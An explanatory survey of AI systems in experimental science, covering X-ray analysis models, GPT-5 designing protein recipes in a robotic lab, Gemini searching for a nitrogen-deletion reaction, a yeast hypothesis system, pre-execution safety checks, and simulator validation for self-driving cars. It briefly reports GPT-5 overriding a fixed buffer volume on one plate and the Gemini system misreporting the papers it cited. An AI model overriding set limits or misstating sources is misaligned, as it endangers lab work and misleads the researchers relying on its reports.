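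In September 2026, Periodic reported results on 134 difficult samples from real experiments. Those with an agreed answer contained about five phases on average. Neon succeeded on 55.3%, while Kimi K2.6 before the extra training succeeded on 2.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached about 40%, according to NetEase's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored below Neon. Neon cost a little over $4 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra cost more than $7. Neon also led on 198 easier problems from chemical systems that Periodic had left out of its training data, so it had learned more than the answers for particular materials.

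The software around a model also matters. Periodic's own tools and databases succeeded 3.8 times as often as a Claude Code set-up with standard X-ray tools, at a similar cost per problem. *AutoXRD* (2026) tested ten language models in 1,340 runs and found that they were better at judging whether to accept a finished analysis than at carrying out the refinement. Its system uses fixed numerical checks instead of the language model to decide whether to accept each step.

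Neon's results show that laboratory data can make a language model much better at interpreting measurements. They don't yet show that the full loop finds better materials, and Periodic is still extending the model to planning experiments and designing recipes. The benchmark also scores models against answers settled by experts, so if those experts tended to mistake disordered crystals for ordered ones, a model could score well by making the same mistake.

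Materials science has no equivalent of the Lean kernel to settle such cases. The start-up Discovered Materials is offering $1 million for solutions to five open problems. Its founders told Fernholz (*A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems*) that even stating a problem with a yes-or-no answer is harder in materials science than in mathematics. Leading AI models worked on the five problems for several days each without much progress.

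The correct structure for a simulated pattern is known, because the program generates the pattern from it. Chen, Bai and colleagues built 200 such problems, each with a single compound. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 27% of the structures without tools and 69% with crystallography software and guidance distilled from earlier attempts. But the simulator left out background signals, misplaced samples and crystals that line up in one direction, all of which can distort real patterns. So the researchers also had agents learn from simulated mixtures that imitated a particular laboratory's samples and instrument. On 15 measured patterns, the resulting guidance improved the average fit and helped an agent identify a compound missing from its reference library. The team could score only the fit for these patterns, because it did not have the true structures.

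## GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory for protein production

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, published an experiment in which the language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein that glows green, and a robotic laboratory tested them. The glow requires much less interpretation than the A-Lab's results, which depended on how a program read X-ray patterns.

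*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of tests over six months. The tests covered 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates and produced almost 150,000 data points. The cost of the protein fell from the best published figure of $698 per gram to $422, and the yield rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre.

### Making protein without living cells

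Manufacturers usually make a protein such as insulin by putting its gene into living cells and growing the cells. Cell-free protein synthesis uses only the cells' contents. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the liquid, called lysate, which still contains the machinery that reads DNA and assembles proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with building blocks, an energy source, salts, and a buffer that keeps acidity steady.

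The best amount of one ingredient depends on the others, and adding more can lower the yield. In GPT-5's last round, recipes without added phosphate made very little protein, those with 5 to 10 millimoles per litre did well, and those with more than 25 made almost none.

The $698 recipe came from Michael Jewett's research group. Olsen, Copeland and colleagues found it by testing 1,231 recipes, using statistical design, machine learning and their own knowledge of the chemistry (*Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, 2026). They released a preprint in August 2025, while GPT-5's experiments were under way.

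### From a plate design to a measurement

GPT-5 wrote each design as a data file for a plastic plate with 384 small wells. A plate held 78 recipes in four wells each, plus controls and samples of purified protein at known concentrations. A program checked that the layout was correct, the ingredients were in stock and the robots could dispense the volumes. Some designs failed these checks, so the team had GPT-5 write twice as many as they needed.

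Ginkgo's software turned the accepted designs into robot instructions, and staff loaded the chemicals. The robots mixed 20 microlitres in each well, usually kept the plate at 30 °C for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed. A program used the purified samples to convert brightness into grams per litre. GPT-5 then received the yields, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. Its part took about an hour per cycle, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

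Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had basic design flaws. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of buffer to fit in more ingredients, so the wells held too much liquid. Joy Jiao of OpenAI, probably describing the same plate, told Scientific American that the model had set the amount of water below zero. In the other plate, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells, so they made no protein.

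### What changed between rounds

| Round | Plates | Different recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results or example recipes |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some extra ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet, a computer, the Olsen preprint, fuller data, better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
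| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A human-written rubric for selecting designs |

These recipes add up to 28,008, but the paper gives a total of 29,527 for the same plates. The larger figures of 580 plates and 36,000 recipes cover the whole project.

The lowest cost per gram fell in every round. Round 2 is some of the best evidence that GPT-5 used its results, because GPT-5 found cheaper recipes with similar yields while testing less than a quarter as many recipes as in round 1. The biggest improvement came in round 4, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that the team had changed too much at once for anyone to tell how much each change contributed.

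The team also varied how it chose among valid designs. In the first three rounds, another language model played the part of a senior scientist and scored each design before it was tested. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in rounds 4 and 5, when the team selected designs at random. This fits Silver and Sutton's complaint about judging experiments before seeing the results, although the team didn't compare the selection methods under the same conditions.

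### What the model and the people contributed

GPT-5's most notable suggestion was to change the form of the nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA. In its notes, it identified the ready-to-use form, nucleoside triphosphates, as a major cost and proposed cheaper monophosphates, which the lysate can convert to triphosphates. It proposed this before it had the Olsen preprint, where the same swap was central. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, counts this among the strongest evidence that the model did more than search through combinations. But three of the nine older recipes that Olsen and colleagues tested already used monophosphates, so GPT-5 could have learned the idea from its training text.

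People chose the problem, the goal and the test protein, and wrote the robots' protocols. They also improved the DNA and the lysate. Jewett called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it is hard to know how much his group's published work helped GPT-5.

Most of the saving per litre also seems to have come from a human decision, to use less lysate and DNA. The Olsen recipe costs $1,676 per litre, of which $143 is for small-molecule ingredients and about $1,530 for lysate and DNA. GPT-5's cheapest recipe costs about $1,280 per litre ($422 × 3.04), of which about $80 is for small-molecule ingredients and $1,200 for lysate and DNA. Lysate and DNA therefore account for about $330 of the $390 saved per litre. Ginkgo's standard procedure put the same amounts of both into every well, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose those amounts.

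If the Olsen recipe kept its yield with these smaller amounts, it would cost about $560 per gram. The saving would be half of the reported improvement, with no change to any ingredient that GPT-5 controlled. But the yield might drop, since Olsen and colleagues found it sensitive to the amount of lysate.

### The missing comparisons

A side-by-side test would settle this, but Smith and colleagues did not run the Olsen recipe in their own laboratory and instead compared their measurements with its published figures. Results can differ greatly between laboratories. When Olsen and colleagues re-ran the older recipes, one with a reported yield of 4.0 grams per litre produced 1.01, and another rose from 0.7 to 1.11. Their own recipe varied less, with yields within about 9% of one another at three sites. Some improvement is likely, because the 27% gain in yield is larger than that variation and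 all six of the best new recipes cost between $422 and $470 per gram, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The experiment also didn't compare GPT-5 with a human team or a standard optimisation program using the same robots under the same conditions, so the result can't show how good GPT-5's designs were for the number of tests. Jewett's group tested 1,231 recipes by hand, while GPT-5 had about 30,000. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* reports that Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, credits the round-the-clock experiments rather than superior intelligence. The companies also had an interest in the outcome. All the researchers are current or former employees, and Ginkgo sells the robotic equipment, as Buntz (2026) notes in *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs*.

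Jewett asked who would win if people had the robots too, and Ginkgo organised a contest to find out. Kelly first planned to match one top scientist against OpenAI's models (The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest*). The company then opened the contest to any team of scientists, according to 张 in *AI杀入科学家“主场”*. It was due to run from mid-October to the end of 2026. There would be three proteins, and Ginkgo's robots would test every team's recipes.

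### Other containers and other proteins

The figures of $422 and 3.04 grams per litre come from 2-millilitre tubes, which staff prepared by hand. GPT-5 had searched for recipes using the small wells, where less oxygen reaches the mixture. The cheapest recipe in tubes yielded 0.29 grams per litre in the small wells, the lowest of the six best recipes. The recipe that yielded the most in the small wells, 0.78 grams per litre, came fifth in tubes. A physical experiment can therefore have a fidelity problem too, if its conditions differ from the ones that matter.

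The team tried one of the six recipes on twelve other proteins. Six of these proteins were visible on a gel, a standard test that separates proteins by size, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The team didn't make the same proteins with the Olsen recipe, so the results don't show which recipe works better for them. Olsen and colleagues had compared their recipe with an older standard one on 23 proteins, and the ingredients for theirs cost less per gram of protein in every case.

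The green protein is unusually stable and easy to make, so a recipe that works for it may not work for a medicine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the improvement still has to be shown for other proteins and cell-free systems.

### Learning from a noisy number

This task suits an AI system because, as with Rainbow's light-emitting nanocrystals, an instrument measures the result directly. Much laboratory work produces less clear results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Some researchers doubt that robotic laboratories will help where progress has no clear measure, according to Nature's *Automated robot scientists spark debate over the future of lab work*.

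A clear numerical result can still be noisy. In some early plates, measurements from wells with the same recipe varied by more than 40% of their average. Staff diluted some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that had formed solid particles. The typical variation fell to 17%.

With four wells, a variation of 17% gives the average a standard error of 17/√4 = 8.5%. The difference between two recipes then has a standard error of about 12%, so a real improvement of 10% is easy to miss. To detect it at two standard errors, the laboratory would need about 23 wells per recipe. At the original variation of 40%, before the staff reduced the noise, it would have needed 128, more than five times as many.

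Selecting the highest scores makes noise more harmful, as it does in a learned world model. If all 7,809 recipes in the last round were equally good, noise would still make the top one look about 32% better than average. The retests in other containers guard against this because a recipe that scored well by luck is unlikely to do so again.

Conditions also differed between plates. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed warm for up to 30 hours instead of 20, and others had only six hours with shaking. The purified samples correct the conversion from brightness to protein but don't correct for a longer reaction. Without data on these differences, GPT-5 can attribute their effects to the recipe. From round 4, it received the actual times and the ingredients' batch numbers.

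GPT-5's choice of recipes can also lead it to wrong conclusions. In the last round, recipes with spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for those without. But GPT-5 chose which recipes contained spermidine, and those recipes may have been better in other ways. Only three of the six best recipes include it. Smith and colleagues consider GPT-5's observation about spermidine and others like it plausible, but say they need further tests.

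### How fast a laboratory gives feedback

On average, each of the six rounds tested about 4,900 recipes, produced nearly 20,000 measurements and took a little over four weeks. The last three rounds took two months, or about three weeks each. GPT-5 designed each whole round before seeing any of its results, so it had only five chances to learn from one round and improve the next. Olsen and colleagues ran 43 smaller rounds, averaging 29 recipes each.

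Over the whole project, the laboratory produced one measurement every 105 seconds on average. Swift, the racing drone, trained on about 33,000 simulated steps per second on one workstation. A step is much less than a complete experiment, but even counting 1,000 steps as one trial, Swift completed about 100,000 trials in 50 minutes. The laboratory would need about four months to make that many measurements. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draw a similar contrast between biology, where feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy, and mathematics, where checking a candidate answer takes almost no resources.

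These figures support Silver and Sutton's suggestion that physical experiments slow AI progress, at least for questions that only an experiment can answer. GPT-5's hour of work was about 0.2% of a three-week round, so even an instantaneous model would have saved almost no time. The reaction took only 20 hours, so it didn't account for most of the delay either. A well-organised laboratory could in principle finish a small round in about a day, roughly 20 times as fast.

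The robots' speed was also modest compared with that of people. Olsen and colleagues needed about 175 hours of laboratory work for 1,231 recipes. At that rate, 36,000 recipes would take about 5,100 hours, or five people working full time for six months. More robots can test more recipes per round, but they can't shorten the reaction. Ginkgo is building a 97-robot laboratory for the US Department of Energy, due to open by 2030.

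The mixtures for about 150,000 wells of 20 microlitres, or 3 litres in total, would cost roughly $4,000 at the price of the final recipe. Early recipes cost more, and this estimate leaves out plates, equipment and staff. Smith and colleagues say that chemicals and disposable supplies, rather than staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in such a laboratory. In March 2026, Ginkgo began selling outside researchers access to its robots from $39 per run. Money may therefore limit this kind of search less than time does, but experiments with animals or patients would be far slower and more expensive.

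### Learning in context and learning in weights

GPT-5 received the results as files to read. The paper describes no training of the model on them, so its weights, or parameters, apparently stayed the same throughout. This is learning in context. If D is the results so far and θ is the model's weights, the model draws its next designs x from

π(x | θ, D).

Only D changes between rounds. If somebody starts a new session without the files, the model has no trace of the experiment. Training on the results changes the weights instead, for example by

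θ ← θ + η∇J(θ),

where J is the average measured score of the model's designs, ∇J is the gradient of that score, and η sets the size of each change. The model then keeps what it learned without the files. Periodic Labs trained Neon on laboratory data in this way, whereas GPT-5's experiment improved a recipe and left the model as it was.

Learning in context needs no training run, but language models have not always managed it. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave models experimental results on genes and molecules, then shuffled the results so they no longer matched the experiments. The models did just as well with the shuffled results, which means they weren't learning from the real ones. Older statistical methods consistently outperformed the models.

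More recent models do better. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested several on choosing which genes to switch off in the next round of an experiment. Every model did worse when the researchers withheld the earlier results. A policy the researchers trained specifically to adapt to such results did better still. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) recommends combining language models with Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to the results and uses its uncertainty to choose the next tests. The language model can supply chemical knowledge when data is scarce, and the optimiser can weigh the measurements as they accumulate.

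Smith and colleagues did not test GPT-5 with its results withheld or shuffled, so the improvement in round 2 is only indirect evidence that it learned from them. They believe their laboratory can now produce enough data for reinforcement learning. A model trained on that data could apply what it learned about phosphate or buffers to the next protein, but it could also apply methods that work only for a green protein in small wells with little oxygen.

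## Gemini and an automated chemistry laboratory in search of a new reaction

Chemists had already published good protein recipes when GPT-5 looked for cheaper ones, and it read one of them partway through its search. An AI looking for an unknown reaction has no finished recipe to copy. In October 2026, Google's model Gemini 4 Argon and Maria, an AI platform built by the chemistry company Molecule.one, searched for a new reaction using Molecule.one's robotic laboratory. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, they came up with a new chemical process and validated it in 31 days.

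### Deleting a nitrogen atom

Many drugs contain two common units joined by a bond between carbon atoms. Chemists often find it easier to join the units through a nitrogen atom, because they have many reliable reactions for making carbon–nitrogen bonds. If they could then remove the nitrogen and join the carbons on either side, they would have the bond they wanted.

Mark Levin's group at the University of Chicago published a way to do this in 2021, and C&EN's *Nitrogen nip and tuck* explains it. A secondary amine, R–NH–R′, where R and R′ are the two units, reacts with a reagent that supplies a second nitrogen atom. The two nitrogens leave together as nitrogen gas, leaving each unit with a carbon atom that has an unpaired electron. These two carbons then bond to give R–R′. The reaction fails unless at least one of them is next to a stabilising group, such as an aromatic ring.

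The idea of deleting a nitrogen was already five years old. Molecule.one makes a narrower claim about a one-pot process, in which all the steps happen in the same vessel. This saves money, but the ingredients for each step have to be compatible with all the others.

Accounts differ on how much of the idea came from the AI. 张 reports that on 2 October people gave Gemini and Maria only loose guidance, asking for valuable new reagents and a one-pot method, and that the system proposed the nitrogen deletion itself within three days. РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, citing Molecule.one, says the researchers set the nitrogen deletion as the task. Either way, chemists already valued the goal. The team's paper calls this type of precise edit a "holy grail" of organic chemistry.

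### The plate that failed

On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, each with two starting compounds. Chemists adjusted the plan, the robots began two days later, and Maria finished analysing the data six days after that. Some promising intermediate products had formed, but the nitrogen was still in place.

Chemists examined the products and found that the cause was an unwanted reaction between two ingredients used in nearly all of the experiments. Neither the chemists who revised the plan nor the AI had foreseen this.

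The plate's 384 experiments amounted to far fewer independent tests, because a fault in a shared ingredient would make them fail together. If each experiment had independently had even a 2% chance of working, the probability of at most one success would have been only about 0.4%. The near-total failure therefore suggested a common cause. Replacing one of the two ingredients in half of the experiments would have left 192 to test the idea itself.

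One experiment that avoided the clash succeeded. A single hit in 384 experiments is weak evidence, because a false positive rate of 0.26% would produce one false hit per plate on average. But this hit fitted the chemists' explanation of the failures, and the chemists ran some validation experiments of their own before the next round.

Gemini and Maria then planned 96 new experiments that replaced the problem ingredient and changed other conditions. Thirty-seven of them worked. In the last automated round, the robots ran seven complete one-pot reactions, and six gave the intended product. With only seven trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

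By 1 November, the team had shown that the reaction works with many starting compounds. This matters because a chemist who wants to make a new drug will usually start from compounds that the team never tried. If the new reaction goes through the same intermediates as Levin's, it probably also needs a stabilising group, which would limit the compounds it works with.

The robots' speed did not limit the search. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* gives the laboratory's capacity as 12,000 reactions a week. At that rate, 384 reactions take about five hours, but the first analysed results came 18 days after the project started. As in the protein experiment, a faster model would have saved little of that time.

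### Checking the product and the claim of novelty

Molecule.one's laboratory identifies products using liquid chromatography, which separates the compounds in a mixture, and mass spectrometry, which measures how heavy their molecules are. Turning R–NH–R′ into R–R′ removes one nitrogen and one hydrogen, making the molecule 15 atomic mass units lighter. The instruments can easily detect this difference, but a molecule's mass doesn't show which atoms are bonded to which. If the new bond formed at a different position on a ring, the mass would be the same. Chemists normally determine where the bonds are with nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives information about each atom's surroundings. The news accounts of the October search mention that chemists ran their own tests but don't explain how they confirmed the structures or established that the process was new.

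An earlier project in the same laboratory had clearer checks. In June 2026, OpenAI and Molecule.one reported that GPT-5.4 and Maria had improved a difficult version of Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms carbon–nitrogen bonds. GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant similar to a compound called TEMPO. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, the laboratory ran 10,080 reactions, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated reactions by hand on a larger scale for 14 pairs of starting compounds. Yields were higher for 11 pairs, including eight for which they more than doubled.

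These tests could have refuted the hypothesis if the additive had made no difference on the plates, or had helped there but failed on a larger scale. To check novelty, Molecule.one searched SciFinder, a database of published chemistry, and asked four outside chemists to review the work. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, described TEMPO's use in this reaction as "underexplored" and said the project was the first to test it broadly. This is a more modest claim than discovering a reaction, and easier to defend. People also did a good deal of the work. According to OpenAI's *AI chemist improves reaction*, they wrote the prompts used to steer and grade the model, chose which proposals to test, corrected some plans and helped with basic laboratory tasks.

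In the October search, the researchers found that the AI had misreported the findings of papers it cited. An experiment can't correct this type of error, because it shows what happens in the vessel, and whether a reaction is new depends on what other people have published. A model that misreads the literature could rediscover a known reaction, confirm it in the laboratory and still wrongly present it as new. The A-Lab's claims of new materials had the same problem.

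Stan Kamil Jastrzębski, a co-founder of Molecule.one, thinks thousands of autonomous rounds might eventually produce science foreign to human thinking. The October search had three automated rounds, and chemists intervened between them.

### Yeast, amino acids and a useful failure

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that tests ideas about brewer's yeast. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, they first assembled about 60,000 facts about yeast in a structured form. They used inductive logic programming to search these facts for explicit rules, which produced 735 small logic programs. They combined these programs with measurements of the small molecules in yeast cells to obtain 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. A language model then designed experiments and translated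 them into robot instructions.

The number of hypotheses is a poor measure of how much the system discovered, because the researchers selected hypotheses about only five of the amino acids for testing. Robots added these amino acids to yeast under chemical stress, tracked its growth, and measured the contents of the cells at the end.

The growth measurements could refute a predicted effect, and the chemical measurements its explanation. For example, arginine was predicted to rescue yeast from lithium but didn't. Glutamate did make yeast more sensitive to the compound spermine, but it didn't build up inside the cells as predicted, so the cause may be another substance further along the same chemical pathway.

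The most interesting result came after the system predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid and an experiment didn't support the proposed mechanism. A statistical model then searched the new chemical measurements for a better candidate and identified aminoadipate, a compound that yeast cells form while making the amino acid lysine. In a second experiment with formic acid, growth rose by about 7% for each additional millimole per litre of aminoadipate. The researchers say nobody had shown this protection before. The second experiment makes it less likely that the match in the first data was due to chance, as the retests of GPT-5's best recipes did for those results.

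The system also stores its failures. When it later proposed that proline protects against formic acid, measurements already in its database contradicted the idea, which saved a laboratory run. They came from an earlier experiment that had used proline as a control. People still set the scientific scope and safety limits, carried plates between machines and refilled supplies.

### Growing crystals one layer thick

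Google's Co-Scientist, a group of cooperating Gemini agents, worked with a reactor for chemical vapour deposition, in which hot gases react to form a thin solid layer on a surface. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think adapted growth recipes to one laboratory's equipment within minutes. The laboratory then grew single layers of three semiconductors (molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide), each on the first attempt.

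Any of the three attempts could have failed, so the result is evidence that the model can adapt a recipe to a particular reactor. It isn't evidence of discovery, because chemists had grown all three materials before. It's also unclear how often an experienced chemist would succeed on the first attempt with the same reactor.

The same team also tried the harder task of making MXenes, layered materials that chemists usually make with hazardous etching chemicals. Co-Scientist designed a safer route, and the reactor produced a layered material that resembles the target. The experiment could have ruled out the route by producing no layers, but it hasn't yet shown that the route works because the researchers still have to confirm the material's atomic structure. TechFeed reports that people led the materials work and gave 25 rounds of feedback on the MXene recipe.

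### What software checks before a robot acts

A laboratory robot can mix chemicals within seconds of receiving a wrong instruction, without a person having to act on it, so developers put several checks between the model and the hardware.

Some checks limit what an AI agent is permitted to do. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a system in which an agent chooses which sample to measure next. Before the instrument runs, software confirms that people have approved the series of experiments, that the agent may use the sample, that the instrument isn't already processing it, that some of the budget remains, and that the measurement method is approved. *PUDA* (2026) also restricts which commands reach the machines. The agent can write any protocol, but a program validates it, and only control software that people have reviewed can move the hardware.

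Other checks look for mistakes in the plan itself. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has a language model check its own protocol against a checklist covering units, delays, solvents and transfers between plates. Separate tools calculate the chemical amounts, and further checks compare the plan with the robot's limits before a person reviews it. *Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026) presents a platform in which Gemini writes the control code, and the user sees the steps as a diagram and can confirm them before anything runs.

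Human review helps but isn't reliable. R&D World reports that AutoLabs did much better when an expert systems engineer worked with it. The engineer still overlooked missing stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a delay that ruined a timed experiment. Non-experts who answered the system's questions made its protocols less accurate than those it produced alone.

All these checks compare a plan with something people have already written down, such as a limit, a list or an approved method. Molecule.one's first plate shows that a plan can pass these checks, with correct units, permitted volumes and chemists' approval, and still combine two ingredients that react badly.

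A longer list of known conflicts would help, but it could never be complete. A laboratory with 200 chemicals has 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million possible groups of three, and whether a mixture is dangerous can also depend on temperature and concentration. When a program finds no recorded conflict for a mixture, the mixture may be safe, or nobody may have tried it. Treating these two cases differently, for example by having a person review every untried mixture or by testing a very small amount first, would be safer than approving both.

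Small volumes limit the damage from unexpected hazards. A reaction produces heat in proportion to its volume but loses heat through its surface. Scaling up from a microlitre to a litre in a vessel of the same shape multiplies the volume by a million but the surface by only 10,000, so each square centimetre has to carry away 100 times as much heat. The clash on Molecule.one's plate delayed the work by a few days, but another unexpected reaction that released a lot of heat could be dangerous in a large vessel. A safe result on a plate therefore doesn't prove that the same mixture is safe in a factory.

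The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a physical test is limited by what it measures. Temperature and pressure sensors can stop a run when something unexpected happens, even if nobody knows the cause. But a laboratory that measures only the final product may miss a toxic gas that escaped during the reaction, and an agent trying to raise the yield would count that experiment as a success.

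## Testing robots and self-driving cars in simulation

Researchers can also use a simulator to test a policy that has finished training. A simulator error during training usually makes the policy perform worse, but during a safety test it can lead people to release a dangerous machine.

### How many miles a safety claim takes

Suppose deaths in crashes of a self-driving car occur at random at a rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than λ, a company has to drive until this chance falls to 5%, which takes

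m = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3.0/λ miles.

American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

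A car with half the 2013 death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, so it would probably fail the first test.

In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported that its cars had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles (Waymo, 2026). Those miles cover many versions of its software, and an old version's record is weaker evidence about a new one. Companies can test claims about minor crashes much sooner than claims about deaths, since testing a claim about a crash type that happens once per million miles takes only about 3 million miles. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't prove a low rate of deaths.

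### Changing recorded drives and sampling rare events

Engineers can replay a recorded drive in simulation with the new software in control. They can turn a single near miss into hundreds of tests by changing the scene, for example by moving a cyclist a metre closer or starting a truck's turn half a second later.

The simulated world has to respond to the car. If engineers only compare the software's choices with a recorded driver's, they can't see how the software's small errors build up, because the recording continues as if the human were still driving. *ZYT-World* (2026) therefore generates new camera images after each movement the software plans. It produces views for seven cameras at four frames per second on two graphics processors. Other drivers also need to react, because a driver replayed from a recording may hit the simulated car from behind when a real driver would have braked.

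Simulators can also produce rare events more often than they happen, then correct for this in the final estimate. Let p(x) be the probability that a mile of real driving contains scenario x, q(x) the probability that the simulator draws it, and c(x) the chance that the car crashes in it. The crash rate per mile is

Σ p(x)c(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · c(x).

Engineers can therefore draw scenarios from q and multiply each crash by p(x)/q(x). This is called importance sampling.

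Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once per million miles, and the car hits the child in 1% of these cases. That is one collision per 100 million miles. A simulator that drew scenarios at their real frequency would need about 10 billion miles to produce 100 collisions. A simulator that starts every run with the child running out needs only 10,000 short runs. Each collision then counts as one millionth of a collision, because the child runs out only once per million miles. With 100 collisions, the random error in the estimated collision rate is about 10% either way.

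More simulation runs reduce random error, but they can't correct a wrong scenario frequency. If the simulation assumes that children run into the road once per million miles, but they really do so twice, the true rate of these collisions is double the estimate. A scenario left out of the simulation adds nothing to the estimate, however often it happens on real roads.

Errors in a simulator's physics can also make an unsafe car look safe. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 14.1 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and 16.1 metres if it brakes at 7. If the simulator uses 8 but the real figure is 7, the simulated car stops in time for a child 15 metres ahead and the real car doesn't. Engineers can vary such settings, as in domain randomisation, to find out how much the result depends on them, but this covers only the settings they think to vary.

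### Waymo's generated roads

Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. In February 2026 it introduced a learned world model that generates such worlds, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive 3D environments. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to generate lidar data (distance measurements made with laser light) as well as camera images.

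Engineers can control a scene through the car's movements, the layout of the road and traffic, or a written description. They can test whether a car that yielded in a recorded drive could safely have gone ahead. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded street, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant on the road.

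Waymo supports its claim of realism with these examples but gives no figures comparing simulated outcomes with real ones. A viewer can judge whether an elephant looks right, but not whether the lidar data is accurate or whether a real elephant would have moved the same way. Dashcam footage gives the scene a more factual start, but the model has to invent what happens once Waymo's software drives differently from the original driver.

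Older methods reconstruct a recorded scene in 3D, and the picture breaks down if the car strays too far from the recorded route. Waymo presents its model's ability to fill in the missing views as an advantage. This does help engineers produce tests, but it also removes a sign that they have run out of data, because a generated picture can look just as good when the model has little data to go on.

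Simulations like these can still expose faults. If the simulated car drives into floodwater, engineers can examine its decision and repeat the situation on a test track. A run without errors is harder to interpret, because the car may have handled the situation well or the simulation may have been too easy.

### Comparing simulated and real outcomes

The usual way to validate a simulator is to run the same trials in simulation and in reality. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70 of 100 real trials and in 62 of the same 100 trials in simulation. The simulator underestimates the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If 10,000 further simulated trials give a success rate of 60%, adding those 8 points gives a corrected estimate of 68%.

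The corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on the real trials alone, which has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If simulated and real outcomes differ in only 12 of the 100 trials, the standard error falls to about 3.4 points.

The correction holds only for trials like those in the sample. Nobody can stage 100 fatal crashes to check a simulator, and a perfect record on safer trials is weak evidence that it predicts fatal crashes correctly. Even for ordinary driving, a simulator that agreed with all 300 real trials could be wrong in up to 1% of cases, at 95% confidence.

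Engineers can check the parts of an equation-based simulator separately, for example by measuring the tyres on a wet track and the sensors in rain, but they then have to assume that the parts also work together correctly in a crash. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a video model needs its own validation because it learned its dynamics from data, and no recording exists of the new futures it generates.

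They also point out that the training recordings mostly contain actions that human drivers chose. A driver who sees a stopped truck nearly always brakes, so the model has few examples to draw on when a faulty policy fails to brake.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones before it.

| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The generated video looks realistic and remains stable |
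| 1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results |
| 2 | The model is valid under stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and it refuses to judge other cases |
| 3 | Testers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure |
| 4 | Under the stated conditions, success in simulation predicts success in reality |

A simulated result would count as evidence of safety only at level 4. The researchers measured parts of the first three levels for two driving models, Vista and Epona. The model that generated better-looking video was worse at following the car's actions.

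The upper levels are still a proposal. Oefinger and colleagues say that general methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs don't yet exist, and that the real failure data needed for level 3 is scarce. Level 4 also requires real outcomes for comparison, so it can't validate a scene nobody has recorded.

### What regulators ask for

In June 2026 the United Nations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global framework for cars that can drive without constant human supervision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, as well as monitoring after release.

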